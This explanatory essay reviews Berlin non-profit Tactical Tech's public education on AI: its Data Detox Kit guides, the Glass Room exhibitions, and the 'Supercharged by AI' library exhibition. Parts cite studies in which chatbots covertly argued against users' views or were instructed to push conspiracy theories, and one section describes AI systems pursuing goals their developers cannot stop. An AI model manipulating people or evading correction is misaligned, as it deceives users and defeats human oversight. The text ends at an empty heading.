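# Tactical Tech's public education on AI: guides, exhibitions and workshops

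## How Tactical Tech came to AI and how it frames it

Tactical Tech is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that teaches the general public about the effects of technology on society. Marek Tuszynski and Stephanie Hankey founded it in 2003. According to Creating Commons' *Tactical Technology Collective, Berlin*, it mostly served activists in its early years, who needed practical help with privacy, digital security and campaigning, and it took up exhibitions only around 2016. Today it makes exhibitions, short guides and workshops for people with no technical background, and much of that work is about artificial intelligence (AI). Tactical Tech says it has worked with more than 500 partners since 2003, been active in over 90 countries and reached over 30 million people. Its funders include the European Union, the Swedish development agency Sida and two postcode lotteries. DuckDuckGo and Proton,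 which offer private alternatives to the big platforms' search and email, also support it.

### From a shop with nothing for sale to AI

Tactical Tech's exhibitions began in Berlin in 2016 with The White Room, which looked like a technology store and displayed art objects about people's relationship with their devices. Later that year it worked with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, to open a stand-alone version in New York called The Glass Room. A London version followed in 2017 and drew nearly 20,000 visitors in three weeks, according to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room website*. Another opened in San Francisco in 2019. Nothing was for sale, and the staff were called "Ingeniuses", after the "geniuses" in Apple's shops.

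In *Lessons to learn*, an interview for Germany's cultural institute, the Goethe-Institut, Willenbrock asked Hankey why Tactical Tech had chosen such an odd format. She answered that the look of aspirational technology already appeals to ordinary people, so Tactical Tech borrowed it to talk about what is wrong with technology. Smaller versions went out to libraries, schools and festivals. By the time of the interview, some time after December 2020, The Glass Room had drawn 168,000 visitors. Tactical Tech now claims 600,000, at 700 events in 73 countries, so more than two thirds of the visits came after the last of the big shops had closed.

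Visitors to the exhibition left asking what they could do about what they had seen, and Data Detox Kit's *The Glass Room* traces the kit's origin to those conversations. The kit, a series of short self-help guides, started as an eight-day programme for managing one's online life, which The Glass Room gave away free. The two are still paired, with the kit offering ways to act on the worries the exhibition raises.

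Tactical Tech's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* describes the organisation as "at the forefront" of work on AI before the recent hype, and its record gives this some support. Hankey spoke about young people and AI at a European cultural institutes' event in December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. During the pandemic, as part of a residency called "Geographies of AI", Tactical Tech made a project on the technologies that governments and companies were using against the virus. Its Influence Industry Project investigated 500 companies that use data and AI for political persuasion. The material devoted to AI came later, with the Data Detox Kit's AI guides in 2024, the library exhibition "Supercharged by AI" on the same subjects, and "Hello AI!", a poster exhibition that organisations can order. Tactical Tech thus came to AI through its work on personal data, and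 it asks much the same questions about AI as it had spent years asking about data, such as who collects it and what they do with it.

### The basic terms

"AI" is a loose term for several kinds of program. Most of those in the news find patterns in many examples and use those patterns to make predictions, which is roughly how Safa Ghnaim explains AI to beginners in Data Detox Kit's *What's the Buzz with AI?*. A recommendation system predicts which video or post a person will click on next. Other software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. This is an automated decision, whether the software makes the decision or only influences it.

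Generative AI is trained on large collections of examples and produces text, images, audio or video at a user's request. Its output is called synthetic media. A text-to-image model makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers prompts with text and can keep up a conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text.

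### Who makes it, who uses it and why

Tuszynski (2023) summed up the organisation's outlook in *There Is Plastic In The Clouds*, writing that technology "has always been about who makes it, who uses it and why." In *The quest to understand influencing machines*, Tuszynski (2024) also asked what the makers get out of it.

Hankey explained the reasoning behind these questions in her interview with Willenbrock. She said that companies that depend on advertising do better the more they know about people and the longer they hold their attention, so they built systems to profile behaviour and capture attention. She also said that engineers design for an ideal person with an ideal purpose, but people use the product in other ways. A company builds WhatsApp to connect people, for example, and does not consider that others will use it for hate speech and political manipulation. In her view, machine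 learning repeats the mistake because developers feed it biased data, including sexist material, and it amplifies the bias.

Hankey's remedy is to design for "society as user". A product team ordinarily checks whether one person can send a message easily. That check doesn't cover how an election is affected when millions of people can forward the same rumour. The idea is good, and it explains why Tactical Tech's materials so often move from the reader's own use of technology to other people's lives. But Hankey says such a method is needed without describing one, and it is hard to see how an engineer would test a product on a society before releasing it.

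In *The Tech Ouroboros*, Tuszynski (2024) discusses the physical and human toll of cryptocurrency and generative AI, comparing both to an ouroboros, a snake that eats its own tail. He argues that users believe they are producing something (coins, pictures, text) but don't see the energy and water they consume. They don't see the workers either. He writes of "the turk in the generative machine", after the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. In his account, the companies in the middle of this chain gather power, while the people at its ends, where the extraction happens, have no say. He gives no figures, so the essay states a position and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

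The same essay also argues that generative AI extracts what people know, generalises it and returns something that resembles knowledge. Tuszynski expects each round to be worse than the last, much as a digital image loses quality with every edit. The systems themselves have instead improved a great deal since August 2024, but the worry still applies to what people read online.

By June 2026 Tuszynski was criticising the companies as a political force as well as their products. In *Regulate me, please*, he found examples among technology firms of five strategies that Stuart Gillespie's book *Food Fights* attributes to tobacco and food companies (dispute, distort, distract, disguise, dodge). He calls this a back-of-an-envelope exercise, which is fair, because anyone who looks for cases to fit a template will usually find them. For firmer support he cites *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026),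 in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues identify 27 ways that companies influence the regulation of AI.

Tuszynski lists the digital literacy programmes that technology companies pay for under "distract". The entry is slightly awkward because Tuszynski heads Tactical Tech, whose own work is teaching digital literacy. Presumably the difference is whether the teaching covers the companies' own conduct.

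He also thinks AI firms have an intimacy with their users that tobacco companies never had. People confide in chatbots, and many come to attribute understanding or feelings to them, a tendency known as the Eliza effect after ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot. He says the attention machine has become an "Intimacy Machine".

### What AI literacy means

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI sensibly and judge its benefits and risks, but much teaching focuses on use. PNNL, a US government laboratory, offers sample prompts for planning a child's birthday party on $150 or learning some Spanish before a holiday. Training material from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) includes a quiz question on which breakthrough took AI beyond simple chatting. The correct answer is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and correct themselves.

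Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines AI literacy more broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers and deployers of AI systems, and people affected by them, to make informed use of AI and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition includes risk but doesn't mention ownership, profit, working conditions or energy. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* takes a similar approach, advising readers to start small and learn by doing, while paying attention to what they share and how the tools use it.

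Tactical Tech teaches something closer to critical AI literacy, which also covers who builds AI, who profits, who does the hidden work and who is harmed. Hankey finds "AI literacy" a difficult term and prefers "digital literacy". She uses it to mean that people understand their technologies well enough to make informed decisions, can respond when something goes wrong and can hold companies and governments to account where necessary.

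The difference is easiest to see in one request to one chatbot. PNNL suggests that a family of four spending $800 a month on food ask for five ways to save $200 without eating worse.

- **A lesson in skills** would point out why the prompt works. It gives the size of the household, the present spending, the target and the limit, so the chatbot has something to work with. If the answer is no good, the family should say why and ask again.
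- **A lesson built on the AI Act's definition** would add that the answer may be wrong, however confident it sounds, and that the family should check it. If a supermarket put the same chatbot on its website, the supermarket's staff would need to know this too.
- **A lesson in Tactical Tech's manner** would ask which company now holds the family's spending details and what it may do with them. It would ask whose idea of a normal dinner filled the training data, who did the poorly paid work of sorting that data, and how much power and water the data centre used. With society as the user, it would also ask what follows when a handful of companies advise millions of households on what to buy.

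The skills lesson is useful the same day, and the others may not save the family any money. But a family that had learned only to prompt would not know there was anything to object to. Tuszynski (2026), in *Don't show me your AI. It is rude!*, reports seeing this gap in workshops, where people who call themselves advanced often mean that they have used ChatGPT for a year and learned some prompting strategies.

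The family cannot answer most of Tactical Tech's questions just by using the chatbot, though. Hankey told Willenbrock that AI literacy is not something "we can just offload onto users" and that governments and public institutions have to take responsibility, although she thinks they are not AI literate yet either.

### Does the framing undersell AI?

The main objection to this approach is that people who hear mostly about hype and harm may underrate what AI can now do. In August 2024, Tuszynski summarized generative AI as "patterns in patterns out". In the 2026 essay on workshops, Tuszynski still tells teachers that what AI cannot do matters more than what it can.

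"Patterns in, patterns out" is a reasonable description of how these systems learn, but it gives very little idea of how far the learning goes, and a reader who takes it as a limit will make bad predictions. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce described AI agents as systems that carry out a job, such as researching a topic or fixing code, for several minutes without a person guiding every step. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who thinks of AI as a machine for remixing text would not expect that. They might pass up help they could use, or dismiss warnings about AI systems acting on their own.

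In *Regulate me, please*, Tuszynski complains that critics call Tactical Tech doomers and Luddites, and treats the charge as a straw man. In *Hello AI! Order our new portable exhibition*, the organisation acknowledges that AI offers "powerful tools for creativity and efficiency" and promises to support visitors in "making up your own mind". Hankey wants a middle ground between enthusiasm and dystopia, arguing that people at either extreme stop engaging with the real problems. The founders do not oppose the technology as such. Tuszynski concedes that AI with specific data and a narrow task can outperform anything that came before it. He admires VFRAME, which trains algorithms to recognise munitions in YouTube videos from Syria and Ukraine for human rights investigators. One theme of Tactical Tech's 2024 residency for more than 50 journalists was how to investigate with AI tools.

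The charge is unfair, but the reply only partly answers the objection, because people need evidence on both sides to make up their own minds. "Hello AI!" mentions powerful tools only in a subordinate clause, and its posters cover subjects such as bias, hidden labour, scams, environmental impact and wellbeing. The list of poster subjects includes chatbots and language models, but not what AI does well.

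### Severe risks

Ghnaim's introductory guide does not mention loss of human control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The topic is also not among the listed poster subjects of "Hello AI!". The guide may make the idea harder to grasp, because Ghnaim tells readers that AI is "just a machine" and that its makers give it rules to follow. Developers do set rules, but a chatbot's behaviour comes largely from its training. The worry about control arises because developers cannot be sure in advance that the chatbot will follow those rules.

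Tuszynski mentions the idea that AI could threaten humanity mainly to dismiss it. In *The quest to understand influencing machines* he lists "AI killing us all", along with a man on Mars, among the scary or impossible stories that come out of the technology industry. *The Tech Ouroboros* describes the prospect of an intelligence smarter than humans, which could end badly if we fail to stay in charge of it, as one of two fantasies that Big Tech exploits. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge. Tuszynski planned to use it with students as an example of a text that deserves a second look, because Steve Bannon was second on the list of endorsers and because the institute stands for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

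These points are all about who tells the story and who gains from it. They are worth making, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, and talk of danger draws attention away from wages and water. But the story could still be true even if it benefits the company. Whether people could lose control of AI depends on how the systems behave and how well anyone can correct them, and Tuszynski doesn't argue about that in these essays.

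Tactical Tech does touch on catastrophe. Hankey has given a talk called "AI, Catastrophe and the Human" at an academic workshop organised by the University of Cambridge, and Tuszynski brings up the military use of AI in his workshops. The everyday harms may also contribute to catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, concentrated wealth and power and other harms could worsen one another until the combined effect is catastrophic. Tuszynski had used the word "polycrisis" for overlapping crises the year before, and disinformation and concentrated power are standard Tactical Tech subjects. A visitor who had learned about them could follow Bales's argument fairly easily, but would have had no introduction to the other path to catastrophe, in which an AI system pursues something its developers never intended and they cannot stop it.

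## The Data Detox Kit's guides to AI

The Data Detox Kit has six guides to AI. Safa Ghnaim wrote five of them in the summer of 2024, in collaboration with the Goethe-Institut in Brazil. She wrote the sixth, on artificial voices, with Australian researchers in spring 2025. The guides are short web pages with tips, quizzes and "Try it!" boxes. The introductory guide also comes as a printable sheet in eleven languages, which libraries hand to visitors at one of Tactical Tech's exhibitions.

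### The four steps

*What's the Buzz with AI?*, the Data Detox Kit's introduction to AI, starts with "Demystify AI". Ghnaim sorts popular tools into text generators, image generators and recommendation systems, and gives good and bad points of each. For example, text generators can pass exams but also get facts wrong.

The next step, "Feel the Weight of AI", is about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. There were more than 8,000 of them in 2023, and they need land, water and energy. A short quiz asks whether the cloud or the airline industry has the bigger carbon footprint, and whether a large data centre uses as much drinking water in a day as 5,000 people or 500,000.

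The third step covers synthetic media. Readers create an image by typing a description such as "cat wearing a red scarf" into a free text-to-image model, then visit a website that shows realistic faces of people who don't exist. In the last step, "Seek Verification", Ghnaim tells readers to treat fear, disgust, awe or anger as a hint to slow down and check, and points them to the International Fact-Checking Network's list of reliable outlets by country.

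The second step includes an outdated number. Ghnaim writes that researchers have found that an AI-enabled Google search uses ten times the energy of a regular one. The figure probably goes back to February 2023, when John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He meant financial cost, but that October the researcher Alex de Vries applied the ratio to electricity in the journal *Joule*. Google had put an ordinary search at 0.3 watt-hours in 2009, and multiplying that by ten gave about 3 watt-hours for an exchange with a chatbot.

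That figure was calculated from a remark. In August 2025, Google published a measurement of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot, slightly less than the old figure for a search. Earlier that year, the research group Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT question. These numbers leave out the energy for training, Google decided what to count in its measurement, and a median barely reflects the long jobs that AI agents now do. Total consumption can also rise while each answer uses less energy. AI does have a physical impact, as Ghnaim says, but the "ten times" claim, probably the fact readers are most likely to remember from this step, is wrong for a short question.

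### Bias, and whether AI follows rules

*Mirror Images*, Tactical Tech's guide to bias, has the best exercise in the set. At the top of the page, Ghnaim asks what sort of person lets a dog sleep in the bed. Further down, Ghnaim asks where these dog owners tend to live, how much they earn and how clean they keep their houses. A reader who has an answer may have over-generalised from a single habit.

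Ghnaim then shows what Perchance, a free text-to-image model, returned on 13 August 2024 for the prompt "beautiful woman": six white women with blue eyes, wavy brown hair and low-cut tank tops. She asks why they look almost identical and invites readers to run the same prompt and compare. The order is clever because readers notice their own stereotyping before they can blame the model.

The exercise also undercuts Ghnaim's line about makers giving AI rules to follow, which appears in three of the guides. Presumably nobody at Perchance wrote a rule that beautiful women have blue eyes. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes each rule, such as one rejecting passwords of fewer than eight characters, and can point to the line of code. A language model starts as billions of numbers set at random. In training, it predicts the next word of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with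 the real word and adjusts the numbers to make the real word slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has picked up grammar, facts and the prejudices of the people who wrote the texts. Image models learn from captioned pictures, and if most of the pictures captioned "beautiful woman" look alike, the model's output will too.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, and they usually place written instructions, the closest thing to Ghnaim's rules, ahead of each conversation. But models differ in how far they follow such instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Some did so very effectively, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

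Ghnaim explains the role of data well elsewhere in the bias guide, so the fix is small. The guide could say "Developers train it on examples and then try to make it follow rules", which is true and about as short as the present wording.

The guides have the least to offer on automated decisions. In the introduction, Ghnaim lists job hiring, college admissions and home loans in a single sentence as uses of recommendation systems, and links to a piece about Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of such software. Calling these recommendation systems is misleading. A bad recommendation usually just leads the user to a dull video, whereas a lender uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay, and the applicant may never know the model exists. Ghnaim doesn't tell rejected applicants what they can do, such as asking for a human review, which European data protection law generally allows when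 software alone has made a serious decision.

### Can AI sway voters?

In *Persuasive Powers*, the elections guide, Ghnaim explains that campaigns sort voters by characteristics such as personality, interests and purchases. Companies now sell campaigns AI tools that write a message for each individual (micro-targeting), draft speeches or generate an avatar of the candidate that greets voters by name. Most of the guide's examples are good. In early 2024, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice advised thousands of Americans not to vote in a primary. In Pakistan, Imran Khan's team used a cloned voice, labelled as such, to let him give speeches from prison. The Indonesian example overstates the avatar's effect. Ghnaim writes that Prabowo Subianto used a cute avatar and "was able to completely rebrand his public image and win the presidency".

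Micro-targeting may not make AI messages much more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that AI messages changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that tailoring them to the person worked much better than using one generic message. They also saw no great advantage for interactive conversation. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message.

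In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

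The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Among the people they reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Advertising is a more realistic comparison for AI than champion debaters, because few campaigns can send a debater to every voter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI also outperformed advertising in experiments with 19,145 people.

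Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups over eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

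These two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, people who sat through a persuasive conversation changed their views quite a lot, at least for a while. But a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through one, which is why Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the risk to democracies. One policy isn't much to generalise from, and a one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company moved all its users the same way. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues there is no evidence yet of AI persuasion working outside studies.

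Ghnaim is right that AI can persuade people, but spends most of the guide on forms of persuasion that seem to matter less. Ghnaim warns readers about secret profiling and fake videos, and writes very little about long, polite, well-informed conversations with AI.

The advice has the same gap. Noticing strong emotions is a sensible defence against a fake video made to enrage people, but it would do little against the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. Participants could barely tell when it was making false claims. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people reported more trust in AI after it argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

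Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a better warning, four sentences long, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone may have prompted a chatbot to persuade them. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about half. It did not significantly lower their trust in generative AI overall. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so a guide read months earlier may well have less effect. Still, this is good evidence that a few lines of AI literacy can protect people, and Ghnaim could easily add them to the guide.

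### Fakes, scams and harassment

People are bad at telling synthetic media from the real thing. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in 2024 and found an average accuracy of about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. In 2025, Sarah Barrington and colleagues found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Older Americans seem to be aware of this difficulty. In a poll cited by AARP, which represents them, only 6% of people aged 50 and over felt very confident that they could spot false information made with AI.

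Ghnaim warns in the introduction that a fake can be hard to spot with the naked eye, and refers readers to fact-checkers rather than asking them to look for flaws such as extra fingers. This is the right advice for a video of a politician, but a fact-checker can't help a reader who gets a phone call from someone who sounds like their daughter.

Tactical Tech's guide to scams, *The Virtual Big Bad Wolf*, has advice for suspicious calls. Ghnaim suggests telling the caller that one is busy and will ring back, then finding the number independently, because scammers can fake a caller ID. This way, the reader doesn't have to judge the voice. Noticing emotions works better here too, since scammers depend on panic, and Ghnaim offers a five-second breathing exercise to interrupt it. Other tips are weaker, such as checking a web address for "G00gle" with zeros, which will catch only careless scammers.

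Tactical Tech's *Whose Voice is it Anyway?* begins with the fact that ten seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. It is the most even-handed of the guides. In an exercise called "Love it or leave it?", the reader clicks through supporters' and opponents' views on voice assistants, cloned politicians and the recreated voices of the dead. Ghnaim mentions the benefits for accessibility and tells readers not to shut AI out altogether. The other guides could use more of this balance. In *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), the ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre that worked on the guide, also recommends agreeing on a family "safe word" for urgent requests.

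Tactical Tech's *The Elephant in the Room* is about online harassment, especially intimate images that people share without consent. AI tools can now make such an image from one ordinary photograph, and it can humiliate the person in it even if everybody knows it is fake, so detection is mostly irrelevant. Ghnaim tells readers to set their profiles to private, report abusive posts, and save a screenshot with the account name and date before the platform removes the evidence. Ghnaim also advises friends to let the target decide whether to involve the police. The guide lists organisations that help, such as StopNCII, which has a tool for getting images taken down. Setting a profile to private is probably the weakest of these measures, because the harasser may be a classmate who already follows the account.

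### What one reader can do

Nearly all of this advice is for individuals to act on. Sander (2020) warns in *What is critical big data literacy and how can it be implemented?* that education about data must not simply shift responsibility to individuals, who have limited ways to opt out. The bias guide illustrates this difficulty. In it, Ghnaim urges readers to ask Tactical Tech's usual questions about ownership, profit and harm, then concedes that the answers may be impossible to find and calls that meaningful in itself. The guide doesn't direct readers who come away suspecting that a few companies hold too much power to a regulator or a campaign.

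Tactical Tech explains in *Data Detox Kit*, a case study of the kit, that it offers personal tips because the people who asked what they could do felt helpless after so much negative news about technology. Sander found some support for this in a study of ten students at Cardiff. One of them felt "depressed" on learning how much companies knew, but later changed several habits. "I don't know if anything I do is actually helping anything, but I try," the student said. Both sides of the argument over personal tips could quote this, since the student kept trying but didn't know whether it helped.

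The reply works for scams, where calling back can stop the theft. It works much less well for a lender's model or a data centre's electricity use. On electricity, the introduction suggests only that readers may be able to challenge the next advertisement that sells AI as a magical "efficiency machine". Adding a collective step to each guide, such as a complaint to a regulator or a question for the local council, would take only a few lines.

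No independent study appears to have tested whether the AI guides change what readers know or do. Sander's *A Critically Commented Guide to Data Literacy Tools* (2019) includes the kit but came out five years before the AI guides. The Cardiff study tested an older Tactical Tech website, Me and My Shadow, along with two tools from other organisations. Ten students spent 40 minutes with them, and a week later most were more careful about privacy. Sander interviewed five of the students after eight months. One had gone back to old habits, two had kept up the change or gone further, and some wanted a reminder because they had forgotten what they meant to do. Because the study was so small and had no comparison group, it is only weak evidence of what the AI guides might do.

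It is also unclear how many people use the kit. Tactical Tech's case study, from around 2020, gives a reach of about 1.5 million since 2018, but Tactical Tech's *Data Detox Kit* page now lists 500,000 people as having accessed its resources. The two figures may measure different things, and neither gives a separate total for the AI guides.

The closest thing to a test is *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), in which Carlon, Khan and colleagues tried out the voice materials in workshops with Australian learning facilitators and digital mentors. They had designed the materials with Tactical Tech, so they were partly evaluating their own work, and the participants were people who teach the public, not the public itself. One finding raises a doubt about teaching through web pages, because, according to the ADM+S Centre, people often learn about AI best through trusted local networks, such as libraries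 and neighbourhood centres, rather than through online modules.

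## Supercharged by AI: an exhibition in Europe's libraries

Tactical Tech had started working with libraries before the Australian workshops. Its exhibition "Supercharged by AI" opened in November 2024 and went to libraries in ten European countries, from Portugal to Ukraine. It has an introductory poster, three large posters on scams, harassment and political influence, and two books on stereotypes in AI images. Tactical Tech explains the title in its launch announcement, *Supercharged by AI* (2024), saying that these harms have always existed online and that AI now makes them worse.

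### Who made it and who paid

Tactical Tech led the project and presents the exhibition under The Glass Room. DensityDesign Lab, a group at the Politecnico di Milano that studies how to show complicated information visually, designed the exhibits. The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) brought in ten national library networks.

The European Media and Information Fund (EMIF), which pays for work against disinformation, funded the project. According to EMIF's *Annual Progress Report 2023-2024* (2024), the project received €393,721 for the eighteen months to the end of May 2025, with 50 library events planned. Four of the 56 applicants in that round got a grant.

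The Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon and the European University Institute in Florence set up EMIF in March 2021 with €25 million from Google. Rappler reported that critics were saying at the time that the tech giants did too little about disinformation. EMIF hoped to find other donors, but its *Annual Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) still shows total contributions of exactly €25 million as of March 2025, two months before the project ended. So Google's money paid for "Supercharged by AI" through EMIF.

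The intermediary matters because donors have no seat on the fund's committees and no say in its priorities. While the call for applications was open, EMIF (2023) told applicants that Google "is not involved in decision making". Outside experts score the applications, and a three-person committee appointed by the foundation and the institute picks the winners. There is no sign that Google influenced the exhibits. The image model on show isn't Google's, but that is weak evidence of independence because the designers had a good technical reason for choosing it.

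The partners are less open than the fund about its donor, Google. In its launch announcement, Tactical Tech thanks EMIF, "managed by Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation", but doesn't mention Google. Maria de Brasdefer of IFLA credits the fund similarly in the federation's evaluation of the project, *Libraries at the Frontline of Equitable AI Literacy* (2025). IFLA's first announcement, *Libraries and Media Literacy*, calls the project "an EU Project" in its title, which could lead readers to think that the European Union paid for it.

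This is awkward for an organisation that teaches people to ask who profits. A company can gain from a gift like this without changing any of the posters, because it can then say that it supports media literacy. Tuszynski himself counts company-funded literacy programmes as a distraction. Tactical Tech could reasonably answer that criticism of AI is a good use of Google's money, but visitors can judge that answer only if they know about the funding. Tactical Tech could tell them by adding a clause to the credits.

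### Printing and translating

The partners sent files to the libraries, and each library printed its own copy. The designers took this approach from The Glass Room's portable edition. In their article *Supercharged by AI*, Aversa, Mauri and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted material that libraries could adapt to other languages and update without starting again.

Translation was the hard part. The harassment poster alone has text fragments from 114 stories, plus labels and notes. The designers therefore linked each fragment to a row in a data table. Translators edited the table instead of the artwork, so they couldn't accidentally move or drop a line in the layout. They worked on all the language versions at the same time.

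With local printing, colours vary from one printer to the next, which is a problem for the harassment poster because it depends on exact colours. The designers used only pure cyan, magenta and yellow, and added a calibration step to the poster's phone app. The Italian libraries saved on printing by sending the same copies from city to city.

Anyone can now download the files from Zenodo, a research archive, where Tactical Tech's *Supercharged by AI* (2024) comes as ten packages.

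### Stereotype Machines

The two books in "Stereotype Machines", one about families and the other about workers, show what a text-to-image model produces when the prompt leaves most details unspecified. The designers used Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges that fits the prompt. Its code is open, so they could run it on their own machine and keep the settings the same.

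They asked for images of a family and of workers for each nationality in the exhibition, using prompts such as "generate Italian workers". They made 40 images per country, threw out the four with the worst distortions (extra limbs, bodies melting into furniture) and laid out the other 36 in a six-by-six grid across two pages.

Visitors first see the grids without the nationalities and can guess them. The book then gives the nationalities and shows the pictures again in layers. The designers cut each image into parts and printed these on transparent sheets over a paper background. In the workers' book, one layer shows the people, with their poses and clothes, and another shows the tools they are holding. Lifting the sheets one at a time makes it easier to notice patterns, such as the same kind of room appearing repeatedly behind people of one nationality.

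It is a good exhibit, and it works for much the same reason as the dog-owner exercise in the Data Detox Kit's bias guide. It also shows the model's defaults, which ordinary use hides. Someone who asks for one picture of a Greek family can't tell whether the grandmother in black is a coincidence. With 36 pictures side by side, visitors can see which details repeat. Nobody asked for a particular number of children or kind of kitchen, so whatever keeps recurring must come from the model.

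The books can't show that the model exaggerates, though. Suppose 30 of the 36 pictures of one country's workers (83%) showed manual labour. If 40% of that country's workers did manual jobs, the model would be roughly doubling their share. If 83% did, the pictures would be accurate, and if 95% did, the model would be underrepresenting manual work. The grid would look the same in all three cases. The 83% would also be a rough estimate, because with only 36 pictures the model's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

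IFLA nevertheless writes that the exercise showed how such models "reproduced and amplified" assumptions about cultural groups. "Reproduced" is reasonable, but showing that a model amplified them requires a comparison with real data. Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg made such a comparison in 2023, using hundreds of Stable Diffusion images for each of several occupations. Women were about 3% of the judges in the images but 34% of actual American judges, so the model amplified the existing imbalance.

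The books could easily include something similar. Aversa and colleagues want readers to ask how many people are in an Italian family, and national statistics offices publish the average household size. Printing that figure beside each grid would let visitors compare the two. A grid for "a family", with no nationality, would also help, because it would show what the word "Italian" adds to what the model draws for any family.

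Some visitors recognised themselves in the pictures, but many thought they were represented inaccurately, and some found the pictures offensive. These reactions give some idea of how it feels to be stereotyped, but they don't settle whether the stereotype is statistically wrong, since a person can fail to recognise their own family in a typical picture.

### Stories of Online Harassment

For the harassment poster, the designers searched English-language Reddit forums for different types of harassment and collected 177 personal accounts. They filtered these by date and for variety, leaving 114. The poster shows each account as a point in a network, positioned according to which of 14 forms of harassment it involves, and many accounts involve several.

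Three kinds of excerpt from each story overlap on the poster. Cyan text gives the platform where the harassment happened, yellow text gives the relationship between victim and harasser, and magenta text gives the motive the designers inferred. To read one kind, the visitor points a phone at the poster, and a web app filters out the other colours. This works because each ink absorbs a different part of the light. Cyan ink absorbs red, for example, so in the red channel of a camera image the cyan words are dark and the others nearly vanish.

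The designers wanted to show individual stories rather than totals. This is a sensible way to teach people to recognise harassment, and the poster corrects the common idea that harassers are always strangers. But the poster is a poor guide to how common each form of harassment is, because the designers picked the cases partly for variety and rare forms take up more room than they would in a random sample. They note that grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child into exploitation, occurs mostly on gaming platforms, but this is a pattern in the stories they chose and may not hold elsewhere.

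The larger problem is that little of this has to do with AI. Aversa and colleagues acknowledge that, when they developed the project, AI "played only a limited direct role in online harassment". They write that it had more influence on how the public saw the problem, particularly through deepfakes, but that deepfakes had also contributed to severe abuse such as sexual blackmail. One of the three main posters in an exhibition called "Supercharged by AI" is therefore largely about harassment by people. The title suits the scam poster better, because cheap synthetic speech and automated messages directly lower a scammer's costs.

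### Too much to read

Some early visitors told the designers they worried about missing details or being unable to read everything. Aversa and colleagues compare the posters to a map, which people use without reading every place name, but haven't yet worked out how to get visitors to use the posters that way.

In *Exhibition Review*, written for a student newspaper at the University of Sheffield, Layton (2025) gave the exhibition two stars out of five. She found four poster boards in a noisy part of the library, with overlapping coloured text that she couldn't read and yellow letters on a white background. The phone app helped, but she thought it defeated the purpose of a physical display. She liked the poster on political influence and called the exhibition a great concept that was "underbaked".

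This is only one review, but its complaint about the phone is serious. Aversa and colleagues write that literacy materials must avoid reinforcing the digital divide, which is a good argument for paper. However, visitors without a smartphone can't read the stories on the harassment poster, and older visitors are among the most likely not to have one.

IFLA found that the material required "competent mediation", and in many places trained library staff took visitors round. In Santhià, a town in northern Italy, pairs of secondary-school pupils explained the exhibits in a video that the library put on YouTube. They had never met the designers, but had evidently understood the material well enough to teach it.

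### What visitors learned

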